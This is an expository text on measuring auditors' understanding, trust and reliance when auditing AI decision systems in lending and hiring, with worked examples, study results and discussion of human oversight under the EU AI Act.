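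| Explanation | Predict the recommendation | Find a change that alters it | Say whether a recommendation is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Text | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Text and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

The explanations had no statistically significant effect on the overall score. The experiment had about 90 people for each type of explanation and was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so the explanations may have helped a little without the effect being detected. Participants could also see everyone's ratings and had already worked through six examples, which apparently let many of them figure out the method.

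The three types of question are harder to compare than the table suggests. The last had only two possible answers, so a guess would be right half of the time, while the others had at least four. One way to adjust for guessing is:

adjusted score = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

With four options for the first two types of question, people without explanations score 0.64 for predictions, 0.36 for changes and 0.64 for spotting errors. The apparent advantage in spotting errors disappears, but questions about changes are still by far the hardest. An auditor who can predict a system's decisions may therefore still struggle to say what would change them, a question central to many audits of discrimination.

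Some studies have found clearer benefits. Waterschoot and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues in which people predicted an algorithm's output better when they could see how it worked. Cheng and colleagues also concluded that letting people interact with an algorithm is important for understanding it. Waterschoot and colleagues cite another study, by Wang and Yin, in which counterfactuals and charts of feature importance improved understanding. A review by Rong and colleagues found mixed results overall.

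### Feeling that one understands

The review by Rong and colleagues found a more consistent effect on perceived understanding, which explanations tended to increase. Explanations can therefore make people feel they understand a model better without improving what they know about it. In an audit, this is worse than no effect, because an auditor who feels sure has less reason to keep testing.

Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. Higher ratings weren't reliably associated with students predicting the model's output more accurately. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in their accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, with a similar range for incomes. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, although they hadn't clearly improved students' accuracy.

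In the experiment on food, people who saw explanations rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations at 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for people who saw only the recommendations. The ratings didn't differ significantly between explanations that used photographs and those that listed ingredients, even though people with ingredient lists were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

Psychologists call one source of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they know how everyday objects work, but often discover large gaps when they try to explain them. Speith and colleagues cite 2002 experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to produce explanations with diagrams and found that they had systematically overestimated their understanding. People easily mistake familiarity for knowledge, so someone who has read a hundred refusal notices may feel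 that they know how the lender decides, even if they have never tried to predict a decision.

A test can reduce the illusion. In the restaurant experiment, participants rated their understanding lower after answering the questions than before. Auditors could use this effect by trying to write down how the system works, or to predict some of its decisions, before they judge whether they know enough.

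Stumpf and colleagues want perceived and actual understanding to match, which they call calibration. General ratings are poorly suited to measuring it. Participants in the restaurant experiment rated their understanding at 5.5 out of 7 on average and got 72% of the questions right, but nobody can say whether that makes them overconfident, because the two scales have no common unit. Stumpf and colleagues also suggest asking how confident people are in each answer. If they give their confidence as a probability, two simple scores become available:

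overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower Brier score is better. Suppose two auditors know only the rule about delinquency and inquiries, and each predicts 14 of the 16 decisions correctly. The first is 95% confident in every answer. The second is 95% confident in 14 answers but only 50% confident about Cara and Dev, having noticed that the rule doesn't explain what happens to people with a short history and high utilisation.

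| | Right answers | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 14 of 16 | 7.5 points | 0.115 |
| Second auditor | 14 of 16 | 1.9 points | 0.033 |

The second auditor gave the same answers but is much more useful, because they know which cases to investigate next. Average overconfidence alone can miss this kind of difference, since it can be close to zero for an auditor who is too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others. It is better to report both scores and look at the confident wrong answers individually.

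### Predicting without knowing why

Someone can predict a system's behaviour without understanding the reasons for it. For example, they could memorise the sixteen lending decisions and answer every question about predictions or changes without knowing that the lender uses penalties. Speith and colleagues accept that prediction doesn't always require knowledge of causes, but they think accurate predictions often depend on some insight into how the system works. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes a similar point with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook.

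Auditors can't realistically memorise the decisions of larger systems. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are more than a million possible combinations, so anyone who can predict new cases must have learned some general pattern. The more serious problem is that the pattern may be wrong. An auditor who thinks a lender's model uses postcode, when it uses a closely correlated factor such as race, can predict most decisions correctly and still report the wrong reason.

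What the auditor needs to understand depends on what the audit report claims. The auditor needs to know only the outcomes to report that the lender refuses one group more often than another, but to report that the lender uses postcode, they need to know what happens when the postcode changes and everything else stays the same. Asking the auditor to predict the effect of such changes can reveal that they are mistaken about the reason for a decision, which asking them to predict ordinary decisions would not.

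Questions about changes to the system require more understanding. Someone who knew the penalties could say whom the lender would approve if it raised its threshold to 1, but the person who memorised the lending decisions couldn't. These questions suit an auditor who has to vouch for the system's future behaviour, as Sam does in the hiring example, but would be unnecessarily hard for one who only has to report on last year's decisions.

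### Lay people and auditors

Hardly anyone in these experiments was an auditor. Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. and Buçinca et al. recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the participants in the restaurant study came from a similar service. The two food experiments took an average of 7 and 10 minutes. A professional auditor may have weeks, can run the model again and usually knows some statistics, so the percentages in these studies are a poor guide to how well auditors would do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. warn that data scientists and domain experts might behave differently.

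Expertise doesn't solve this problem, however. Waterschoot and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which machine learning practitioners who had tools for interpreting models worked faster but less accurately. Hase and Bansal tested students who had relevant training and had passed a screening test, but most explanations didn't clearly help them. Experts may also be more inclined to trust their own impression that they understand a system. If so, they need an objective test at least as much as lay people do.

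The practical solution is to test the auditors who will sign the report, using the system they are auditing. This needn't take much extra work if they can submit cases to the model, because the queries that the audit needs anyway can serve as the test. Before running each case, the auditor writes down the expected decision, their confidence in it and the factor most likely to change it. Each confident mistake then identifies a part of the system that the auditor doesn't yet understand.

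## Self-reported trust: what an auditor's confidence is evidence of

When auditors write down how sure they are of each prediction, they are rating their own knowledge. A trust questionnaire covers their attitude to the system, which is broader. In the Dagstuhl list, Stumpf and colleagues say that the auditor "should believe that they trust the system". They word it this way because they define self-reported trust as the extent to which someone believes they trust the model. The word "should" is harder to defend, because some systems don't deserve trust.

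### Trust in the system, the explanations and the findings

Suppose an explanation of a lender's model names race as a reason for refusals, and the auditor confirms this by changing race alone and watching the decisions reverse. The auditor should now distrust the system, but trust the explanation and feel confident in the finding. Other results call for other combinations:

| What the audit found | Trust in the system | Trust in the explanations | Confidence in the findings |
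|---|---|---|---|
| The explanations reveal discrimination, and tests confirm it | Low | High | High |
| Thorough tests find no discrimination, but the explanations are false | High | Low | High |
| The explanations look reasonable, but nobody has tested them or the model | Undecided | Undecided | Low |

A competent auditor with enough evidence should always end up highly confident in the audit's findings. The Dagstuhl criterion, however, is about trust in the system, which should be high only if the system is good.

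Questionnaires can easily confuse trust in an explanation with trust in the model it explains. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reworded a scale for trust in automation to ask about explanations, with statements such as "This explanation is reliable". An auditor could strongly agree with this about a notice that truthfully reports a discriminatory reason. Anyone who read the score as trust in the lender's model would get the result backwards.

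An auditor also has to say what they trust the system to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call this the contract in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, and insist on making it explicit. A model might predict defaults accurately while treating two groups of applicants differently, so an auditor could trust its accuracy but distrust its fairness. Stumpf and colleagues specify a contract in their hiring example by asking whether people believe they can rely on the AI to make fair predictions.

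Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trustworthiness is therefore a property of the model, while trust is a person's attitude and reliance is what the person does. An applicant with only one lender to choose from may rely on that lender's model without trusting it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests that one reason studies disagree about whether transparency increases trust may be that researchers don't separate trust from reliance.

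Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust, an auditor might not trust the system, whatever the audit finds. They say trust requires a person to accept vulnerability to the model's actions, and that an expert can check a model without being vulnerable to it, much as a teacher assesses students. A wrong verdict could ruin an auditor's reputation, but auditors take that risk whether they pass a bad system or fail a good one, so they are trusting their own findings rather than the system.

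### What trust questionnaires measure

The most widely used trust questionnaire in AI research comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system".

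According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the scale's developers tested single words but published statements, and didn't report how they turned the words into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original scale skews towards positive ratings. This is a serious flaw for an audit, where too much trust is usually more dangerous than too little.

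Two recent studies tested the scale on AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Everyone saw one system work well and the other fail.

| Video | Average trust (1–7) | Average distrust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot gives absurd answers, such as that the sky is brown | 2.00 | 4.81 |
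| Car drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seems not to slow down for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

In two experiments reported in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), 540 people read descriptions of systems such as a medical app or a virtual assistant. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for systems described as having good performance or integrity than for those described as having bad performance or integrity. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. A three-statement version of the questionnaire gave similar results in further studies, which makes it practical to ask about trust repeatedly during an audit.

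These effects are large, and people answered consistently across statements. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, the full scale scored 0.94 out of a maximum of 1 on a standard measure of this consistency. But consistent answers don't show that a questionnaire measures the right thing. The faults in both studies were also obvious, so the results show that trust falls when people see a system fail, but not whether it falls when the fault is hidden, as it often is in an audit.

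The usual practice of combining all twelve ratings into one score also has a problem. Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that they were opposite ends of one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.70, and two separate attitudes fitted their data better than one. Neither version fitted well, though. On a measure of misfit that Scharowski and colleagues wanted below 0.06, the version with one attitude scored 0.157 and the version with two scored 0.103. They also concede that the split may partly be an effect of wording, since people sometimes misread negative statements.

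Even so, their advice to report trust and distrust separately makes sense for an audit. Suppose one auditor has no evidence yet and answers "not at all" to all twelve statements. Another has good evidence that the system is accurate and also that it is unfair, and averages 5 on the trust statements and 6.6 on the distrust statements. Combining the ratings means reversing the distrust statements, so that 1 becomes 7:

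- auditor with no evidence: (7 × 1 + 5 × 7) / 12 = 3.5
- auditor with strong evidence both ways: (7 × 5 + 5 × 1.4) / 12 = 3.5

The combined score is the same for an auditor who has learned nothing and one who has found a serious problem.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed a scale for systems that come with explanations, partly from Jian and colleagues' statements. Stumpf and colleagues complain that this scale tends to include concepts other than trust, but don't say which. The same complaint applies to other questionnaires. One that Hoffman and colleagues discuss has only two questions, the second of which is whether people are prepared to rely on the system. Another, used in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, is labelled "subjective reliance" and includes statements about the system's honesty and its developers'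 good intentions. An auditor may believe that a lender's developers had good intentions and still find that their model discriminates.

Stumpf and colleagues also suggest betting, where people say how much they would stake on the model giving a correct output. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if two applicants who differ only in postcode get the same decision. An auditor who would pay up to 90 cents for it treats the chance of that as about 90%. That number is easier to compare with evidence than a trust rating of 6 out of 7, although some people dislike gambling and would pay less than they think the ticket is worth. If the audit's verdict affects who wins, the bets should use points rather than real money, because an auditor with a financial stake in the verdict is no longer objective.

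### The case for asking auditors about trust

Stumpf and colleagues don't argue for including trust in an audit, but there is a reasonable case for it. Other people use an audit verdict as an endorsement. Jacovi and colleagues describe how people without expertise can come to trust a system because an expert vouches for it. If an auditor signs a report that calls a lender's model fair but wouldn't personally trust the model to treat applicants fairly, either the report overstates the evidence or it leaves out a concern the auditor has.

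An auditor's concern may be valuable even if the auditor can't explain it. Suppose an auditor knows only one of the lender's rules, which is to refuse people with a delinquency and many inquiries. After reading a few hundred refusals, the auditor feels uneasy about how many of the applicants are young. That rule doesn't explain the pattern, but the lender's penalty for a short history with high utilisation might, so the unease would be a good reason to look next at the applicants who incurred that penalty.

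Unease can also come from the auditor rather than the system. McGrath and colleagues found that people who generally trust machines gave higher trust scores to the particular systems described to them. Auditors should therefore give a reason for a low score, and the audit form should have space for them to write it. Hoffman and colleagues note that, of the scales they reviewed, only the two-question scale let people answer in their own words.

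A stated level of confidence can also show that an auditor has done too little testing. Suppose an auditor tests 60 pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode, finds no difference in the decisions, and reports being 95% sure that the postcode affects fewer than 1% of pairs. If it affected exactly 1%, a sample of 60 would still show no difference 55% of the time. The auditor's confidence must therefore come from something other than the test, and a reviewer can ask what.

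All of this supports asking auditors how much they trust the system. It gives no reason to want a high answer.

### Explanations without content

Trust can rise when people have learned nothing new about a system. In the classic experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier to copy a few pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed. Agreement rose to 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and to 93% when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

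Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, repeated the idea with a simulated app that recommended meals. They gave ten people no explanations, ten people real ones, and ten people empty ones, such as that the app needed their details because the algorithm required them. Participants then rated the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations":

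| Explanations | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Empty | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Real | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Real explanations got more "strongly agree" responses, so their content may have mattered somewhat, but the groups were too small to tell. All participants had an IT background, so technical training doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

False explanations may have a similar effect. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them the guesses of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw reasons written by ChatGPT that were unrelated to how the guesses were made. Fewer people in this group followed the AI, and they were more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting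 it more. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that reported trust can rise while people act more cautiously.

Language models that help with audits may also gain confidence from explanations that don't make them more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge another model's forecasts of household energy use. Written explanations didn't make the judges more accurate on any of five tasks. An explanation of the wrong forecast raised their stated confidence about as much as an explanation of the right one, although the increase was borderline statistically significant.

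Other studies didn't find this placebo effect. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people who saw explanations that made little sense to humans underestimated an image classifier's accuracy. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people when to claim their American state pension. Empty explanations left people no more satisfied with their practice session than no explanations did. But people were equally satisfied with an AI agent that gave empty explanations and one that gave real ones, even though the real ones led to better decisions on a later test. *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only if people thought a human had written them.

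The evidence is therefore too mixed to say that empty explanations usually increase trust. But the results from Nourani and colleagues also count against the Dagstuhl criterion, because people's opinion of the classifier depended on how sensible its explanations looked, regardless of its accuracy. An auditor's trust could be too high or too low for the same reason.

### Bad systems and professional scepticism

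Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects to treating any increase in trust as a success, because a good explanation of a poor model should make people trust it less. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that trust in a piece of optimisation software rose whether the explanations were rules, pictures or sentences. By Miller's argument, that increase is a success only if the software deserved more trust than people had given it before.

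This objection means that the Dagstuhl criterion should not be used as a target. Suppose a lender's model uses race, and one explanation reveals this while another hides it. An auditor will trust the lender more after reading the explanation that hides it. If the criterion gives higher scores for more trust, the misleading explanation will score higher. Applying the criterion only to systems that pass the audit could avoid this problem, but nobody knows which systems those are until the audit is over.

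Financial auditors reached a similar conclusion long ago. International standards for auditing company accounts require professional scepticism, which includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. Under these standards, an auditor who believes that a company's managers are honest still needs persuasive evidence. The standards cover financial statements, but the same reasoning applies to audits of AI models, because in both cases the company under audit often supplies much of the evidence and wants to pass.

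A sceptical auditor bases their trust in a system on what the audit finds, so they can finish with great confidence in the system if the evidence justifies it. An auditor who distrusted every system would be as useless as one who trusted every system, because neither would respond to the findings.

### Scoring trust by its response to evidence

Jacovi and colleagues propose testing trust by measuring it, making the model more or less trustworthy, and measuring it again. They call trust warranted to the extent that it follows the change. For example, people may trust a model because of its attractive interface. If they trust it just as much after someone makes its predictions worse, their trust was unwarranted, even if the original model was excellent.

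A single measurement of an auditor's trust can't show whether that trust is warranted, because it can be at the right level by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also says that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

Miller applies the idea to explanations. Suppose one group of auditors sees a sound model and another sees a faulty one, and neither group knows which it has. With one type of explanation, average trust is 5 out of 7 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one. With another type, it is 6 for both. Only the first type helps auditors tell the models apart, even though the second produces more trust.

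Telling auditors about the fault would make this test too easy. Almost anyone's trust will fall after hearing that a system is broken, so the auditors have to discover the fault from the explanations or their own tests. The experiment also needs cases in which trust should stay the same:

| What the auditor learns | Trust in the system should | Trust in the explanation should |
|---|---|---|
| A true explanation reveals a fault, and tests confirm it | Fall | Rise |
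| A true explanation reveals no fault, and thorough tests find none | Rise | Rise |
| The explanation has no content | Stay the same | Stay low or undecided |
| Tests show that the explanation is false, but find nothing wrong with the decisions | Stay much the same | Fall |

The empty explanation shows which auditors gain trust just from reading something reassuring, and the sound model shows which ones become suspicious of everything. In the last row, an auditor might reasonably trust the company less and test the model further, but a false explanation alone doesn't show that the decisions are unfair.

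Even when trust moves in the right direction, it can move by the wrong amount. Suppose an auditor is 80% sure that a lender's model ignores the postcode, and thinks that if the model does use it, the decision will differ in 1% of pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If the decisions match in 100 random pairs, the auditor should become 92% sure, and after 300 pairs, 99% sure. If a single pair then gets different decisions, and the model always treats the same application the same way, the auditor's confidence should drop to zero. An auditor whose trust fell only from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale would have badly misjudged the evidence.

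A seven-point scale also penalises sceptical auditors, because someone who starts at 1 can't go any lower when a fault appears, while someone who starts at 7 for no good reason can drop a long way. Asking for the probability of a specific claim largely solves both problems, since an auditor with no evidence can start undecided and a reviewer can work out roughly what probability the evidence supports. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) comes closer to this by asking participants whether they think each of the AI's answers is correct, as well as how much they trust it, so researchers can count how often they accept a wrong answer.

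The revised Dagstuhl criterion still includes the auditor's self-report and treats the auditor's attitude as worth recording in the audit, but it no longer requires the auditor to trust the system. Instead of "How much do you trust this system?", the auditor answers a question like "How sure are you that the postcode never changes a decision, and what result would change your mind?" The answer is evidence about the auditor's judgement, and it is evidence about the system only if that judgement has proved reliable on cases with known answers.

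## Team performance and reliance: the argument for leaving them out of audits

People can rely on a system they don't trust, so researchers who study explanations also measure whether people follow the system's advice (reliance) and how good the resulting decisions are (team performance). Stumpf and colleagues leave both measures out of audits. The argument for leaving them out is good, but it applies to fewer audits than they suggest.

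### Scoring a person and a model together

Stumpf and colleagues suggest scoring the team with the same metric one would use for the person or the model alone, such as accuracy for loan decisions. Reliance is harder to measure, because a person who agrees with the model may have reached the same decision independently. Most researchers therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the model's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

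Suppose three loan officers review the same 20 old loans, and the lender already knows which borrowers repaid. Before seeing the model's advice, all three make the same decisions and get 13 right. The model gets 15 right. The officers and the model are both right about 10 loans and both wrong about 2. They disagree about the other 8, and the model is right about 5 of those. Nobody changes a decision when the model agrees with it. When the model disagrees, Erin switches to its answer 6 times, and 4 of those switches are correct. Farid also switches 6 times, but 5 of his are correct. Gail switches all 8 times.

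team accuracy = correct final decisions / all decisions

switch rate = switches to the model's answer / initial disagreements

overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

underreliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

| | Erin | Farid | Gail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Switch rate | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Overreliance | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Underreliance | 7% | 0% | 0% |
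| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Farid makes better decisions than Erin at the same switch rate. Gail is as accurate as Erin but adds nothing to the model. Farid is better than the other two at *appropriate reliance*, which means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither accuracy nor the switch rate measures this.

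Overreliance and underreliance come closer to measuring the effect of the advice, but they include cases in which the advice changed nothing. Erin followed wrong advice on four loans, and on two of them she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. The last two rows of the table leave such cases out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives their formulas, which use only cases in which the officer's initial decision differed from the model's. Relative AI reliance is the share of disagreements with a correct model in which the officer switched to the model's answer, and relative self-reliance is the share of disagreements with a wrong model in which the officer kept the initial decision.

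For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If an officer puts the risk of default at 10%, the model's estimate is 30%, and the officer settles on 25%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it in full. As with the switch rate, a high weight is good only if the advice was good.

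### Four premises

The argument for leaving these measures out of an audit can run as follows:

1. An audit asks whether a system meets a criterion, not whether someone decides well with its help.
2. The auditor does not take the system's advice, so there is no reliance to measure.
3. Team performance mixes the quality of the explanation with the model's accuracy, the user's skill and the difficulty of the task.
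4. A team can perform well with a system that breaks the criterion.

If the first two premises are true, the audit isn't meant to assess team performance or reliance. The other two premises are meant to rule out using team performance as indirect evidence. If performance also depends on things other than the explanations, a good result doesn't show that the explanations are good. Nor does it show that the system is acceptable if a team can do well with a system that breaks the rules.

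A hiring example illustrates the last point. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 20 in each group are qualified. One screen passes all 20 qualified men, 12 of the qualified women and nobody else. Another passes 17 qualified and 5 unqualified applicants from each group. In both cases, the recruiter follows every recommendation.

| | Discriminatory screen | Even-handed screen |
|---|---|---|
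| Team accuracy | 96% | 92% |
| Men who pass | 20% | 22% |
| Women who pass | 12% | 22% |
| Qualified women rejected | 40% | 15% |

Team accuracy is higher with the discriminatory screen. Reliance doesn't distinguish the two screens, because a recruiter who accepts every recommendation has an overreliance of 100% with both.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with real models in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They trained models to predict how well 528 people would do at adding up numbers, as a stand-in for job performance. A hiring model that used gender and nationality was right 91.3% of the time, and one without them 84.5%. (These figures may be too high, since there was no separate test set.) Professionals then chose whom to "hire" and were paid according to how well the people they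 chose had done. Most of them would have earned more by following the discriminatory model completely than they did by deciding for themselves, so a performance measure would have given them a higher score for discriminating.

### How much of team performance is the explanation?

The clearest evidence that team performance is a mixture comes from an experiment that used the same interface and the same pool of participants for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, report two of its results:

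| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photos of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The team scored 21 points higher on birds than on reviews, although the AI was no better at birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI.

Their meta-analysis found the same pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. An auditor with only a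 team's score would therefore learn more about the relative skill of the person and the model than about the explanations.

Newer evidence makes the point about explanations less certain. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse experiments on generative AI, and the October 2026 run covered 420 papers. The two averages were similar to before (0.53 and −0.35), but this time teams gained more over people alone when the AI gave explanations. That is a correlation across experiments that also differed in other ways, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the pipeline. Still, the argument for exclusion shouldn't rest on the claim that explanations don't affect performance. The premise about mixing requires only that other things affect performance too.

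The weak point of the premise is that a controlled experiment can separate these influences. If the same people review comparable cases with and without an explanation, using comparable models, the difference in accuracy is the effect of the explanation. Stumpf and colleagues themselves recommend such a comparison when the explanations are meant to improve a model.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the eight versions of Shapley values whose stability they had compared. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on health, credit, income and fraud. Participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four most important features with short written reasons. They decided whether each case was a risk, then rated their confidence and how clear the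 explanation was.

| Result | Finding, as an odds ratio (1 = no effect) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with no explanation | 0.76 to 1.19 across the eight versions, none reliably different from 1 |
| Confidence, compared with no explanation | 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58 for the three versions with the largest effects |
| Accuracy, as the model's error on a case increased | 0.19 |

No version improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement, because plausible values for the best version range from about 0.8 to 1.7. The model's errors had a much larger effect, which supports the premise that team performance is a mixture. Part of that effect may come from case difficulty, since people can also struggle with cases the model gets wrong.

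The study also tested whether technical scores predicted what people thought of an explanation. Fidelity scores had no positive association with clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when an explanation concentrated on fewer features. An auditor therefore couldn't have used a fidelity test to identify the versions people would find clear. The auditor also couldn't have used team accuracy to identify the versions with high fidelity, so it is no substitute for a fidelity test.

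Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the rise in confidence as a warning sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Their worry is reasonable, but they didn't measure reliance directly. Participants saw the model's score before making any decision, so there is no way to count how often the score changed their minds.

### Audits of human oversight

The premise that there is no reliance to measure holds for auditors, but many other people, such as recruiters, loan officers and nurses, take the system's advice, and the law sometimes makes them part of the safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. The system must enable them to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. An audit of this requirement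 therefore examines how people rely on the system.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to audit human oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. The auditor can also watch overseers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. Checklists are cheap, but an overseer could satisfy every item and still approve every mistake. Tests with real overseers cost far more, and their results may not apply to another workplace.

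Overseers' actual mistakes seem to matter under Article 14, because its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could reply that the article requires it only to *enable* good oversight. But if trained overseers with good tools hardly ever catch an error, it is hard to see how the company has enabled them to.

The measures from the loan example suit this kind of test, but the auditor needs both overreliance and underreliance, because an overseer who rejected all advice would show no overreliance. Errors may also be too rare to give a clear answer. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an overseer who reviews 200 will meet about 10 errors, and catching 8 of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. The auditor can insert extra errors, but overseers may look harder once they notice that errors have become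 common.

Simpler substitutes for measuring team performance, such as activity logs and questionnaires, don't work well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that did programming work. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied widely between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. An auditor who relied on logs or a questionnaire would have thought the oversight was fine.

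Accurate explanations don't guarantee good oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues showed 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany a series of 12 pairs of applicants. Some participants had no AI, some had a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a discriminatory one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, and in one example a man got two pluses for gender and a woman two minuses. This group followed the discriminatory model as much as others followed the fair one. Participants without AI tended to favour women, but those with the discriminatory model favoured men. An audit that checked only whether the explanations revealed the use of gender would have passed them, even though the oversight failed.

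The same experiment shows why a low rate of reliance isn't enough for a pass. Participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the model's grades were two steps apart. The grades had a weak influence on any one decision, but it was enough to reverse the direction of the bias. The influence was much stronger in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated recommendations that favoured one racial group. People chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI or with neutral recommendations, but chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time when the recommendations were biased. Some followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor. An auditor can't explain the gap between 55% and 90%, because the two experiments differed in too many ways, and can't assume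 that either figure applies to the company under audit.

Some overseers don't take advice on individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes regulators among the people who oversee AI, and they intervene by, for example, requiring a company to retrain a model or withdrawing its approval. The premise holds for them, as it does for most auditors. It fails again if an auditor uses an AI assistant to examine the model. The auditor then relies on the assistant, so a reviewer should check how often the auditor accepts its mistakes.

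### Audits of a whole decision process

Many criteria apply to decisions, which models often don't make. For example, a law against hiring discrimination applies to the employer's final choice, which may depend on a model's ranking and on the recruiter's habits and available time.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, measured how much this matters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. When recruiters there start work on a vacancy, they see a list of candidates recommended by a model. They can use it, ignore it and search the database themselves, or do both. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, using data from 58,765 vacancies over 27 months:

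| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the model's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |

An American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as unacceptable. Kaya and Bogers use it only as an illustration, since it may not apply in Europe. By this rule, the model fails on its own but the process that includes it passes, so the result depends on which of the two is audited.

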